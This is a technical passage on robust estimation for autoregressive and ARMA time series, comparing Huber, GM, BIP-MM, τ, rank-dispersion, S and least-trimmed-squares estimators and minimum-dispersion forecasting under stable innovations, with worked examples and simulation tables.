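For LAD, the formula for efficiency relative to least squares becomes 4f(0)²σ², where f(0) is the density of the innovations at zero. For normal innovations this equals 2/π, or about 64%, the same as for the median. The table shows relative efficiencies for four distributions, including the earlier mixture, in which 5% of innovations have five times the usual standard deviation, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. Values above 1 mean that the estimator is more precise than least squares.

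| Innovations | LAD | Huber, c = 1.345 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Normal with 5% outliers | 1.29 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

On clean normal data, Huber's estimator needs only about 105 observations to match 100 for least squares. With t-distributed innovations, least squares needs 189 observations to match 100 for Huber's estimator and 162 to match 100 for LAD. Huber's estimator is the safer general choice, since it loses to LAD only when the innovations have a sharp central peak. (LAD has a separate theory for infinite variance, where these ratios no longer apply.)

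### Why additive outliers defeat a plain M-estimator

The figures in the table apply when every extreme value is an innovation outlier. In that case the large innovation a_T contributes ψ(a_T/s) y_{T−1} to the estimating equation, a bounded number times an ordinary regressor. One period later the regressor y_T is extreme but the residual is ordinary at the true φ, so the M-estimator gives this informative observation full weight.

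An additive outlier of size ω makes the residual one period later about −φω. Huber's ψ of that residual is at most c in absolute value, but the estimating equation multiplies it by a regressor of about ω, so the product is unbounded. Suppose that φ = 0.8, the series has a standard deviation of 1 and 100 observations, and the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.6. The term with the outlier as regressor adds about −1.345 × 0.6 × ω to the sum. The ordinary observations offset this only if φ̂ falls, and their sum rises by about 82 per unit decrease in φ̂, because 82% of normal residuals lie inside Huber's cut-off. An outlier of five standard deviations therefore lowers φ̂ to about 0.75, and one of ten lowers it to about 0.70, compared with about 0.64 and 0.4 for least squares. The estimate falls more slowly with Huber's loss, but it still goes to zero as the outlier grows.

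In a short series it may not even do that much. In the eight-period series with the additive outlier, 1, 2, 1, 8, −1, 0, 1, 0, least squares gave 0.06 and Huber's estimator gives −0.03. Huber's estimator downweights the equation in which 8 is the response. But the step from 8 to −1 distorts the estimate, and that equation keeps its full weight because, with φ̂ close to zero, its residual is less than 1 in absolute value. The bisquare gives −0.06.

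De Luna and Genton put the breakdown point of M-estimators for autoregressions at zero, the same as for least squares. This is right for Huber's loss, but the bisquare can reject both equations that an outlier contaminates if the outlier is large and rare. The bisquare fails when outliers are more frequent. In an AR(1), each isolated outlier spoils two residuals at the true φ but only one at φ = 0. With enough outliers, avoiding one bad residual per outlier reduces the total loss more than fitting the ordinary data well does, and the minimum moves to zero. Muler and colleagues observed such a threshold in the frequency of outliers for an M-estimator with a bounded loss. The threshold depended on φ in an AR(1) and was zero in a first-order moving average.

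### Downweighting leverage points

A generalised M-estimator, or GM-estimator, also limits the effect of the regressors. The Mallows version multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the regressor alone:

Σ w(y_{t−1}) ψ(r_t / s) y_{t−1} = 0

*Robust estimation of stationary continuous-time ARMA models via indirect inference* (2018) suggests a Huber-type weight w(y), which is 1 when |y| ≤ k and k/|y| otherwise. |w(y)y| then never exceeds k, which limits the effect of any single equation. With k set at 1.345 times the robust scale of the series, the step from 8 to −1 in the short example gets a leverage weight of 0.25. The estimate rises from −0.03 to 0.29, still well below the true value of 0.5.

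As *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) points out, Mallows weights reduce the influence of good leverage points, which fit the rest of the data, as well as bad ones, and this lowers efficiency. On clean normal data the loss is small. The regressor weights and the residual weights each have 95% efficiency, so together they have about 90%. The loss is much larger with heavy-tailed innovations, where the extreme regressors provide most of the information. With Student t innovations with 3 degrees of freedom and φ near zero, the leverage weights reduce the precision of Huber's estimator by about a third, and its advantage over least squares falls from 89% to about 26%.

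The Hampel–Krasker–Welsch version downweights good leverage points less because its cut-off for the residual depends on the regressor. Its terms have the form ψ(|y|u)/|y|, where u is the standardised residual. When |y|u is small, this equals u, so an extreme regressor with a very small residual keeps its full weight. Schweppe's estimator works in the same way, and *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) describes it as dampening a residual only when it is large compared with the leverage of its observation. However, *Robust Linear Regression* cites a proof by Carroll and Welsh that Schweppe's estimator is inconsistent when the errors are asymmetric.

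All these versions become less robust to outliers as the order of the model rises. According to de Luna and Genton, the breakdown point of a GM-estimator for an AR(p) is positive but at most 1/(p + 1). This is consistent with the fact that each isolated outlier contaminates p + 1 equations. For a monthly model with twelve lags, the limit is below 8%.

### ARMA models and estimation by simulation

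GM-estimators are not robust in models with moving-average terms, because the residual recursion carries one outlier into all later equations. RA-estimators, which Bustos and Yohai proposed in 1986, replace each product of two residuals in the least-squares equations with a bounded function of them, but they have the same problem. *Estimation of time series by Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2026) still uses the RA-estimator as its robust benchmark for an ARMA(1,1) model.

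To avoid the recursion, De Luna and Genton fit an autoregression of order r to the data with a GM-estimator, even though the true model is an ARMA. They then simulate a long series from the ARMA model with trial parameters, fit the same autoregression to it by an ordinary method, and adjust the trial parameters until the two fits agree as closely as possible. Only the fit to the real data has to be robust, because the simulated series contains no outliers. Like the GM-estimator, the final estimates have a bounded influence function and a breakdown point of at most 1/(r + 1).

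They tested the method on 500 series of 100 observations from an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5. When 5% of observations had additive errors with 100 times the variance of the series, the maximum likelihood estimates averaged 0.63 and −0.32, so the moving-average coefficient had the wrong sign. The simulation-based estimates averaged 0.78 and 0.42. On clean data, their efficiency relative to maximum likelihood was 59% for φ and 75% for θ. Part of this loss comes from matching autoregressions rather than from robustness, because a non-robust version of the method reached only 63% and 82%. A longer autoregression approximates the ARMA model better but has a lower breakdown limit, which was one-seventh for the order r = 6 used here.

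### Stopping an outlier from entering later residuals

Muler and colleagues change the way the residuals themselves are computed. They start from an auxiliary model called bounded innovation propagation, or BIP. In an ordinary ARMA model each innovation affects later values in proportion to its size. In the BIP model it affects its own period in full but later periods only through a bounded function η:

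y_t = μ + a_t + Σ λ_i σ η(a_{t−i} / σ)

Here σ is the innovation scale and the λ_i are the ARMA model's weights on past innovations. The function η leaves ordinary innovations unchanged. In the simulations, η(u) equals u up to 2, then falls to zero at 3 and stays there.

For an ARMA(1,1) with mean zero, the residuals of this model follow the recursion

r_t = y_t − φ y*_{t−1} − θ r*_{t−1}

r*_t = σ η(r_t / σ)

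y*_t = y_t − r_t + r*_t

The starred quantities r* and y* are cleaned versions of the residual and the observation. If the residual is within two standard deviations of zero, cleaning changes nothing. If it is more than three away, r* is zero and y* is the model's forecast for that period. The next residual then uses this forecast instead of the outlier.

In the short series with the additive outlier, with φ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the ordinary residuals in periods 4 and 5 were 7.5 and −5. The recursion still gives 7.5 in period 4, but it then replaces the observed 8 with its forecast of 0.5. The residual in period 5 becomes −1 − 0.25 = −1.25, close to its clean value of −1, and the later residuals are the same as in the clean series. The outlier therefore produces only one bad residual, which an M-estimator can handle.

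The same recursion does harm with innovation outliers. In that series, replacing the 8 with 0.5 discards a true value, and the next residual is 2.75 instead of −1. Muler and colleagues therefore compute both kinds of residual and use whichever fits better.

Their procedure adapts the MM-estimator from regression, which has two stages:

- In the first stage they look for the coefficients that give the residuals the smallest robust scale. This is an S-estimator, a type that belongs with the minimum-dispersion methods. They do it once with ordinary residuals and once with BIP residuals, and keep the smaller scale. The scale is an M-scale, the s that solves (1/n) Σ ρ_1(r_t/s) = b. With b at half the maximum of ρ_1, its breakdown point for independent data is one half.
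- In the second stage they hold this scale fixed and minimise a second bounded loss, ρ_2, again with both kinds of residual. The final estimate is the one with the smaller loss. This ρ_2 is quadratic up to two standard deviations and flat beyond three, so it treats most clean residuals exactly as least squares does.

If the data follow an ARMA model without outliers and are not white noise, the estimator selects the fit based on ordinary residuals in both stages once the sample is long enough. The estimate is then consistent, and if the innovations have finite variance, it is also approximately normal with the same variance as an ordinary MM-estimate. The proof assumes a symmetric, single-peaked innovation density. With asymmetric innovations, the estimates of φ and θ can still be consistent, but the estimated mean may not be. Earlier estimators that cleaned the series with a robust filter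 were asymptotically biased and had no distribution theory, so forecasters could not compute their standard errors.

Muler and colleagues compared the methods on 500 series of 200 observations each. The contaminated series had equally spaced additive outliers of size 4 or 6 in 10% of periods. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 and an MA(1) with θ = 0.5.

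| Estimator | AR, clean | AR, size 4 | AR, size 6 | MA, clean | MA, size 4 | MA, size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.6 | 103 | 189 | 4.2 | 128 | 215 |
| MM, ordinary residuals | 4.5 | 85 | 132 | 4.6 | 115 | 159 |
| MM with BIP | 4.2 | 14 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 25 | 6.5 |
| Robust filter | 5.4 | 11 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 31 | 21 |

With outliers of size 6, the BIP estimates were nearly as accurate as on clean data, while the MM-estimates with ordinary residuals were not much better than maximum likelihood. Almost all the gain therefore came from stopping the propagation rather than from the bounded loss alone. The BIP and robust-filter estimates were less accurate with outliers of size 4 than with size 6, because many of the residuals from the smaller outliers could also have come from ordinary innovations. On clean data, the BIP estimates were 80% to 86% as efficient as maximum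 likelihood.

The outliers in this experiment were isolated and regularly spaced, which suits a method that replaces a bad value with a forecast from good ones. The method also performed well on a real series of monthly telephone installations from 1966 to 1973. For an AR(2) fitted to the year-on-year changes, maximum likelihood gave coefficients of 0.48 and −0.17, and the BIP estimator gave 0.42 and 0.36. After a shock of 1, the maximum likelihood model predicts 0.48 one month later and 0.06 two months later, while the BIP model predicts 0.42 and 0.54. The median absolute deviation of the residuals was 27% smaller for the BIP fit.

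### The tau version

The difficult part of the MM procedure is the search for starting values, since a bounded loss can have many local minima. Muler and colleagues used a grid, which is practical only for up to about three coefficients. Muma and Zoubir (2016), in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation*, keep the BIP residuals but replace the two stages with a single objective, the τ-scale:

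τ² = s² × (1/n) Σ ρ_2(r_t / s)

Here s is the M-scale defined earlier. The factor s² makes the τ-scale resistant to outliers, and the average of ρ_2 makes it efficient on clean data. The estimator reduces to least squares when ρ_2(u) = u²/2, because s cancels, and to the S-estimator when ρ_2 = ρ_1. As before, Muma and Zoubir compute the scale for both ordinary and BIP residuals and keep the smaller value.

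A single objective allows an autoregression to be fitted one lag at a time. For an AR(1), the program evaluates the τ-scale over a grid of coefficients between −1 and 1 and picks the one with the smallest τ-scale. It then adds a second lag, searches over the second partial autocorrelation only, and updates the first coefficient with the Durbin–Levinson formula, a standard recursion from an AR(p − 1) to an AR(p). Each step searches over one number, so the method needs no starting values. For ARMA models, Muma and Zoubir clean the data with a long autoregression, fit the ARMA model to the cleaned series by an ordinary method, and use the result as the starting point for fitting the original data.

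They tested the estimator on 1,000 series of only 75 observations each, from an AR(4) with coefficients 2.76, −3.81, 2.65 and −0.92. This model produces strong, slowly fading cycles. In one test they added a single outlier with five times the standard deviation of the innovations. In another they added a patch of twenty positive outliers, 27% of the data, drawn with five times the standard deviation of the series. The table shows the average estimate of the first coefficient, with its standard deviation in brackets. The τ-estimator in the table is tuned for 95% efficiency in large samples.

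| Estimator | Clean | One outlier | Patch of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.73 (0.07) | 2.22 (0.43) | 0.53 (0.17) |
| BIP, MM | 2.77 (0.35) | 2.76 (0.37) | 2.59 (0.59) |
| BIP, τ | 2.76 (0.26) | 2.72 (0.28) | 2.46 (0.73) |
| Robust filter | 2.43 (0.60) | 2.21 (0.65) | 1.64 (0.46) |

A single modest outlier in 75 observations badly biased the maximum likelihood estimates, and with the patch of outliers they bore almost no resemblance to the true model. The two BIP estimators resisted the outliers about equally well, which Muma and Zoubir attribute to their shared starting point. However, the τ-estimator did better on the first coefficient than on the others. With the patch, its average estimate of the fourth coefficient was −0.63, about a third too small in absolute value.

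In the clean column, the τ-estimate is much less efficient than the nominal 95% suggests. Its standard deviation is almost four times that of maximum likelihood, so its variance is almost fifteen times as large. In another of their experiments, with 1,000 clean observations from an ARMA(4,4), the standard deviations of the two estimators were practically equal. Large-sample efficiency figures are therefore a poor guide to how efficient these methods are in short series with several lags, which are common in macroeconomics.

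Muma and Zoubir also tried a tuning that favours robustness over efficiency. It raised the standard deviation on clean AR(4) data from 0.26 to 0.38, but brought estimates closer to the true value under heavy contamination. With additive outliers in 40% of the ARMA(4,4) observations, the estimates of a coefficient of 1.66 (in absolute value) averaged 1.53 with this tuning and 1.08 with the efficient one. In Agostinelli's view, time-series analysis still lacks a completely satisfactory robust procedure.

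### Robust autocorrelations

A simpler route is to estimate the autocorrelations robustly and calculate the coefficients from them. In an AR(1), φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. In an AR(2) with autocorrelations ρ(1) and ρ(2), the Yule–Walker equations give

φ_1 = ρ(1)[1 − ρ(2)] / [1 − ρ(1)²]

φ_2 = [ρ(2) − ρ(1)²] / [1 − ρ(1)²]

Each autocorrelation is computed directly from the observations, so there is no residual recursion to spread an outlier. Estimating the coefficients also requires no search for starting values.

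The best-known robust estimator of autocorrelation, by Ma and Genton, compares the spread of the sums and differences of y_t and y_{t−h}. The variance of y_t + y_{t−h} is proportional to 1 + ρ(h), and that of y_t − y_{t−h} to 1 − ρ(h), so the difference between the two variances divided by their sum is ρ(h). Ma and Genton replace each variance with the square of a robust scale estimate, the lower quartile of the absolute differences between all pairs of values.

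Montañés and Ruiz instead use the forward ratios y_{t+h}/y_t. For a normal series with mean zero, these ratios have a Cauchy distribution centred on ρ(h). Leonid Hurwicz proposed the median of the lag-1 ratios as an estimate of φ in 1950. Montañés and Ruiz extend the idea to every lag and add two more precise versions. One maximises the Cauchy likelihood as if the ratios were independent. The other, which they recommend, needs only an average. It first turns every ratio larger than 1 in absolute value upside down, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1. If z̄ is the mean of these values, the estimate is

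ρ̂(h) = tanh(2.745 z̄ + 1.034 z̄³)

The constants approximate the exact relation between ρ(h) and the expected value of z. When the mean of the series is unknown, the sample mean is subtracted before the ratios are formed.

An outlier enters two of the ratios, once in the numerator and once in the denominator. After the inversion, both ratios are close to zero, however large the outlier is. In the short example, the 8 produces 1/8 and −1/8. These values pull the estimate towards zero, but only by a limited amount. If 10% of periods have isolated outliers, about 19% of the ratios contain at least one. Even infinitely large outliers of random sign would then lower an estimate of 0.5 only to about 0.42.

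On clean data, the robust estimates are much less precise than the ordinary autocorrelation. For an uncorrelated series, their large-sample variance is larger by a factor of 2.47 with the median, 2 with the likelihood version and 2.06 with the average. With 100 observations, the 95% band for the average is ±0.28 instead of ±0.20, so weak autocorrelations are harder to detect.

Montañés and Ruiz simulated 5,000 series of each kind, with 50, 100 or 200 observations, from AR(1) and first-order moving-average models with unit variance. Outliers of random sign and size 3 or 5 occurred with probability 10%. The table shows average lag-1 estimates for an AR(1) with 200 observations and normal innovations, with the mean squared error times 1,000 in brackets.

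| Estimator | φ = 0.5, clean | φ = 0.5, size 5 | φ = 0.9, clean | φ = 0.9, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 (8) | 0.22 (92) | 0.88 (3) | 0.37 (303) |
| Ma–Genton | 0.49 (10) | 0.46 (12) | 0.88 (3) | 0.87 (4) |
| Average of ratios | 0.49 (16) | 0.45 (19) | 0.88 (4) | 0.84 (8) |

With φ = 0.9, the correct four-step forecast puts a weight of 0.66 on the last value. When φ is estimated from the contaminated data, the weight is 0.50 with the average of ratios and 0.02 with the ordinary autocorrelation.

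At lag 1, the Ma–Genton estimator was more accurate than the ratio estimator in every column of the table except the one for clean data with φ = 0.9, where the two were almost equal. The argument for the ratio estimator is based on longer lags and inference. At lag 5, outliers distorted the Ma–Genton estimates about as much as the ordinary ones, while the ratio estimates hardly changed. The Ma–Genton estimator also has no known large-sample distribution, so it has no significance bands. The bands for the ratio estimator come from theory for uncorrelated series, and Montañés and Ruiz only conjecture that normality also holds for correlated series.

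None of the estimators performed well when outliers faded over several periods. In a moving average with a true lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.4 and outliers of size 5 that halved each period, the ordinary estimate averaged +0.14, Ma and Genton's estimate −0.20, and the average of ratios −0.16. When such outliers were added to 200 observations of white noise, a standard joint test of ten autocorrelations at the 5% level wrongly rejected the hypothesis of no autocorrelation 84% of the time with ordinary estimates and 18% of the time with the average of ratios.

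Robust autocorrelations estimated separately for each lag may not be the autocorrelations of any stationary series, so a model fitted to them can produce forecasts that diverge. For ARMA models, the number of autocorrelations that could be matched also grows with the sample, and the forecaster has to choose among them. Guerrier, Molinari and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Two-Step Wavelet-Based Inference for Time Series Models*, instead match wavelet variances, which measure how much a series varies at time scales of 2, 4, 8 and more periods. A series of 1,000 observations has at most nine of them. Guerrier and colleagues estimate each one with a bounded M-estimator, then choose the model parameters that reproduce them. They compute the robust weights only once, before choosing a model, so they treat outliers the same way for every candidate model.

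## Minimum-dispersion prediction and estimation

"Minimum dispersion" refers to two methods that have little in common. The first is for forecasting when the innovations have infinite variance. It takes the model's coefficients as known and picks the forecast whose error has the smallest stable-law dispersion. The second estimates the coefficients by minimizing a robust or rank-based measure of the residuals' spread. The S-estimators in the first stage of the MM procedure are an example of the second method.

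A minimum-dispersion forecast follows an extreme last value however large it is, while an estimator based on a robust scale can ignore it.

### Forecasting when the variance is infinite

Forecasters usually rank forecasts by mean squared error. With α below 2 this ranking fails, because every forecast error contains the next innovation and so has infinite variance. The dispersion is still finite, and it has a simple formula. Suppose the innovations are independent and symmetric stable with dispersion c, so that each has the characteristic function exp(−c|u|^α). Multiplying an innovation by a weight w replaces u with wu, and adding independent terms multiplies their characteristic functions. The sum Σ w_i a_i therefore has the characteristic function

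exp(−c Σ|w_i|^α |u|^α)

This is again a stable distribution with the same α, and its dispersion is

c Σ |w_i|^α

At α = 2, this is the rule that variances add with squared weights. A weight of 0.1 then contributes 0.01 to the sum, compared with 0.1 at α = 1, so small weights matter more when the tails are heavy.

The error of any linear forecast is a weighted sum of innovations, so the error distributions of all linear forecasts have the same shape and differ only in scale. The forecast with the smallest error dispersion therefore has the narrowest prediction interval at every confidence level. If α is above 1, it also has the smallest mean absolute error.

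*Minimum error dispersion linear filtering of scalar symmetric stable processes* (Stuck, 1978) used this criterion to extend the Kalman–Bucy filter, which tracks an unobserved process from noisy measurements, to stable processes. The interest was partly practical, since Stuck and Kleiner had earlier studied telephone signals and concluded that stable innovations represented them better than normal ones (Nassiuma, 1992, *Inference for Time Series Models with Stable Errors*).

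Cline and Brockwell (1985), in *Linear prediction of ARMA processes with infinite variance*, applied the criterion to ARMA forecasts and showed that it does not require exactly stable innovations. If the tails follow a power law, a weighted sum is very large almost only when one of its terms is very large. The chance that w_i a_i exceeds x in absolute value is the chance that a_i exceeds x/|w_i|, or about C|w_i|^α x^(−α). Adding these chances gives

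P(|Σ w_i a_i| > x) ≈ C x^(−α) Σ |w_i|^α

The sum on the right is the same as before, so the forecast that minimises it also has the fewest very large errors.

### The best forecast in a moving average

Take the MA(1) model X_t = a_t + θa_{t−1}, and suppose only X_1 is available for forecasting X_2. The forecast is bX_1, and its error is

X_2 − bX_1 = a_2 + (θ − b)a_1 − bθa_0

so its dispersion is c(1 + |θ − b|^α + |bθ|^α). With θ positive and α above 1, the best b lies between 0 and θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − b)^(α−1) = θ^α b^(α−1), and taking both sides to the power 1/(α − 1) gives θ − b = θ^(α/(α−1)) b. Allowing for negative θ as well, the solution is

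b = θ / (1 + |θ|^(α/(α−1)))

When α is 1 or less, the dispersion has no minimum between 0 and θ, so the best b is either 0 or θ. If |θ| is below 1, the best b is θ. If |θ| = 1, both values give the same dispersion, which confirms Nassiuma's warning that the best forecast need not be unique when α is below 1.

*On Linear Estimators for some Stable Vectors* (Chouity, Hannoun et al., 2026) derives the same coefficient as a special case of a formula for any two weighted sums of two independent stable variables. It also derives the conditional mean, the average of X_2 over all cases with the same X_1. For normal data the conditional mean is the best linear forecast, but here it is a different linear forecast, with coefficient θ/(1 + |θ|^α). The table compares the two forecasts for θ = 0.5, with dispersions in multiples of c.

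| | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-dispersion coefficient | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| Conditional-mean coefficient | 0.400 | 0.369 | 0.348 | 0.333 |
| Error dispersion, minimum-dispersion coefficient | 1.050 | 1.118 | 1.189 | 1.250 |
| Error dispersion, normal-theory coefficient of 0.4 | 1.050 | 1.121 | 1.208 | 1.300 |
| Error dispersion, conditional-mean coefficient | 1.050 | 1.127 | 1.227 | 1.333 |

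As the tails get heavier, the minimum-dispersion coefficient rises and the conditional-mean coefficient falls. Suppose X_t = a_t + 0.5a_{t−1}, α = 1.5, most innovations are around 1 in size and X_1 is 100. Either a_1 was about 100 and X_2 will be about 50, or a_0 was about 200 and X_2 will be of ordinary size. The first explanation has a probability of about 74%, so the conditional mean of X_2 is about 37. The minimum-dispersion forecast is about 44, which is closer to the more likely outcome, and it approaches 50 as α falls towards 1.

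The gain over the normal-theory coefficient is small. At α = 1, very large errors are 4% more frequent with the normal-theory coefficient of 0.4 than with 0.5, and at α = 1.5 the gain is only 0.3%. The gain also shrinks as the history grows, because earlier values help identify which innovation was large. For example, if a_0 was 200, then X_0 was about 200 too. With five past values instead of one, the 4% falls to 0.7%.

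For an autoregression, minimum-dispersion prediction does not improve on the usual forecast. The error of the usual forecast contains only future innovations, and any other weighting of past values adds independent terms that raise the dispersion. The best AR(p) forecast is therefore the same for every α, provided the last p values are available.

### Why the forecaster still needs α

For a moving average with a short history, the formula for b contains α. In the example, if α is 1.2 and the forecaster assumes 1.5, the dispersion is only 0.6% above its minimum.

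Forecast intervals depend on α much more. In an AR(1), the dispersion of the h-step error is c(1 + |φ|^α + … + |φ|^((h−1)α)), and the width of the interval is proportional to this sum to the power 1/α. With φ = 0.8, the interval for the distant future is 1.67 times as wide as the one-step interval at α = 2, 2.3 times as wide at α = 1.5 and five times as wide at α = 1. A forecaster who knows the coefficients exactly but assumes normal innovations will therefore get both the shape of the error distribution and its growth over time wrong. (Estimating α from data has difficulties of its own, which belong with the theory of infinite-variance errors.)

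In one class of stable models, the best coefficient does not depend on α. Chouity and colleagues multiply two correlated normal variables by the same heavy-tailed random factor. The minimum-dispersion coefficient and the conditional mean then both equal the ordinary regression coefficient. In a time series, such a shared factor would make all innovations in the sample large or small together. Volatility clustering partly resembles this, but the stable ARMA models assume independent innovations.

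### Why these forecasts are not robust to outliers

The minimum-dispersion forecast is linear in the last value, so a recording error of size ω in X_1 shifts the forecast by bω, however large ω is. In the MA(1), this shift grows as the tails get heavier, because b rises from 0.4 to 0.5. An X_1 of 100 could also be a typing error, in which case the best forecast is close to zero. The criterion doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes that the model generated every extreme value.

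Filters built on the same criterion have the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster estimates a stable signal from one measurement with additive stable noise, and the scale of the signal is twice that of the noise. The formula from Chouity and colleagues gives the best weight on the measurement as 0.80 at α = 2, 0.89 at α = 1.5 and 0.98 at α = 1.2. At α = 1 or below, the weight is 1, so the filter's estimate is the measurement itself. A robust filter would instead lower the weight when the measurement is extreme.

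### Estimators that minimise a robust scale

In the second meaning of the term, the coefficients φ are unknown, and the estimate is the value of φ that minimizes a measure of the spread of the residuals r_t(φ). *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* (Salibian-Barrera and Yohai, 2006) points out that least squares is the case where this measure is the root mean square. Replacing the root mean square with a robust scale gives a robust estimator.

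An S-estimator minimises the M-scale of the residuals, which is the value of s at which the average of ρ(r_t/s) is half the maximum of the bounded loss ρ. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai use the bisquare, rescaled to a maximum of 1, with tuning constant c = 1.547, which makes s equal to the standard deviation for normal residuals. Each residual then adds at most 1/n to the average, so extreme residuals cannot bring it up to 0.5 on their own if they make up less than half of the sample. The breakdown point is therefore one half, since s stays finite in that case but has to grow with the extreme residuals once they are the majority.

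Least trimmed squares (LTS) minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals:

r²_(1) + r²_(2) + … + r²_(h)

where r²_(1) is the smallest squared residual, r²_(2) the next smallest, and so on. If h is about half the sample, the breakdown point is again about one half. Peter Rousseeuw proposed the method in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984), along with the estimator of the title, which minimises the median squared residual. That paper asked whether a breakdown point this high was possible at all in regression. For GM-estimators the limit was 1/(p + 1) with p regressors, and none of the other proposals up to then reached 30% even with a slope and an intercept.

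One of those earlier proposals was the rank dispersion of Jaeckel, in *Estimating Regression Coefficients by Minimizing the Dispersion of the Residuals* (1972). It weights each residual by a score that depends on its rank. With equally spaced scores, the quantity to minimise is

D(φ) = Σ [R_t/(n + 1) − 1/2] r_t

where R_t is the rank of r_t among the n residuals. The smallest residual has a weight of almost −1/2 and the largest a weight of almost +1/2, so D measures how far apart the residuals are. It is proportional to the sum of |r_s − r_t| over all pairs of periods. A large residual enters D linearly, much as it enters Huber's loss.

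Rank dispersion protects against large innovations but not against leverage points. With one lag, the estimate is a median of the slopes between all pairs of points (y_{t−1}, y_t), weighted by the distance between the two regressor values in each pair. In the earlier eight-period series with the additive outlier, 1, 2, 1, 8, −1, 0, 1, 0, the pairs that involve the regressor value of 8 have 68% of the weight. The estimate is −0.25, while the true value is 0.5. D depends only on differences between residuals, so it implicitly allows for an intercept. Least squares with an intercept gives almost the same estimate, −0.26.

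### Efficiency and the second step

The table gives large-sample figures for clean normal data. Breakdown points here count bad equations, not bad observations.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 100% |
| Rank dispersion, equally spaced scores | 0 | 95% |
| S-estimator, c = 1.547 | 50% | 29% |
| S-estimator, c = 2.937 | 25% | 76% |
| LTS, half of the equations kept | 50% | 7% |
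| LTS, three-quarters kept | 25% | 28% |
| LTS, half kept, then reweighted | 50% | 82% |

At 7% efficiency, trimmed squares needs about 1,400 observations to match the precision of least squares with 100. Discarding half of the equations at random would leave an efficiency of 50%. Discarding the half with the largest residuals lowers efficiency much further because the choice depends on the trial coefficients. As φ moves away from its best value, some of the retained residuals grow and are replaced by others that have shrunk. The trimmed sum therefore rises only slowly around its minimum, and noise can easily shift the minimum. For normal data, the efficiency is P − 2q f(q), where P is the share kept, q is the cut-off in standard deviations and f is the normal density. With half kept, this is 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071. The S-estimator is more efficient because its weights fall gradually.

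A second step can recover most of the lost efficiency. The program divides the residuals from the robust fit by the robust scale, drops the equations whose scaled residuals exceed a cut-off such as 2.5 in absolute value, and runs least squares on the rest. On clean normal data, a cut-off of 2.5 drops only about 1% of the equations. The second fit falls slightly short of full efficiency because the choice of equations to drop depends on the first fit, but only about 9% of the first fit's error carries over. MM-estimates and τ-estimates, described above for ARMA models, also reach high efficiency, but they reduce the weight of large residuals gradually instead of dropping equations at a cut-off.

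Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen (2025) prove in *Least Trimmed Squares* that trimmed squares, without a second step, can have the same large-sample distribution as least squares applied to the good observations alone. They assume that h is the true number of good observations and that every outlying innovation is larger than every good one, so trimming removes almost nothing but outliers. This result is consistent with the 7% figure, which applies when there are no outliers and the statistician trims half of the data as a precaution. The efficiency of trimmed squares therefore depends mostly on how well h matches the data.

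An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate when contamination is below that point. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai list the largest possible bias for estimators with a breakdown point of one half, in a regression with standard normal regressors and errors. With 10% contamination, it is 0.88 for the S-estimator and 1.02 for LTS. With 20%, it rises to 1.65 for the S-estimator and 2.02 for LTS. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, the regressor's standard deviation is 1.67 times that of the innovations, so the corresponding errors in φ with 10% contamination are about 0.53 and 0.61. These are worst cases, but an estimate of 0.27 instead of 0.8 would be nearly useless for forecasting several steps ahead.

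### Finding the minimum

Both criteria can have many local minima. The usual approach is to draw small random subsets of equations, fit each exactly, and use the fits as starting points. At least one subset has to be free of outliers. If 20% of the equations contain outliers, getting a 99% chance of such a subset requires drawing 398 subsets for 20 coefficients, more than 322,000 for 50, and more than 22 billion for 100.

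Improving each start reduces the number of starts needed. For trimmed squares, the program repeatedly refits by least squares to the h equations with the smallest residuals, which never raises the criterion. For S-estimators, Salibian-Barrera and Yohai use a reweighted least-squares step and prove that it never increases the scale. They tested this on samples of 400 observations with 36 coefficients and 10% outliers at a high-leverage point. When the outliers lay on a line with a slope of 1.3 (the true slope was zero), their algorithm ended at the wrong minimum in 1% of samples, compared with 65% for the fast algorithm for trimmed squares.

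### The breakdown point in an autoregression

A breakdown point of one half means half of the regression equations, and an isolated additive outlier in an AR(p) can contaminate p + 1 of them, one where it is the response and p where it is a regressor. Outliers in a share 1/(2(p + 1)) of the observations can therefore contaminate half of the equations. This limit is 25% for an AR(1), 10% for an AR(4) and less than 4% for a monthly model with twelve lags.

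Outliers that occur in patches spoil fewer equations each than isolated ones. In an AR(4), ten consecutive outliers spoil 14 equations, while ten isolated outliers can spoil 50, so the limit on the share of outliers would rise to about 36%. But if the values in the patch are nearly equal, coefficients that sum to one fit most of its equations well, which can lead the estimator to the wrong fit.

Even with isolated outliers, trimmed squares can fail well below the limit. As with the bisquare, the reason is that setting φ to zero in an AR(1) leaves one bad residual per outlier instead of two. In the short series, for example, the outlier spoils two of the eight equations (counting the one for period 1, with a starting value of zero), which suggests keeping six. Dropping the two spoiled equations gives φ̂ = 0.57 and a sum of squares of 4.71. Dropping the equations whose responses are 8 and 2,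 while keeping the step from 8 to −1, gives a sum of only 3.49. The trimmed-squares estimate therefore uses this second subset, which gives φ̂ = −0.09.

In a long series, the share of outliers that drives the estimate to zero depends on φ. If the outliers are isolated and extremely large and trimmed squares keeps half of the equations, this share is about 23% for φ = 0.8, about 10% for φ = 0.5 and about 2% for φ = 0.2. A strong autoregression is better protected because setting φ to zero makes the ordinary residuals much larger. Losing a coefficient of 0.2 does little harm to forecasts.

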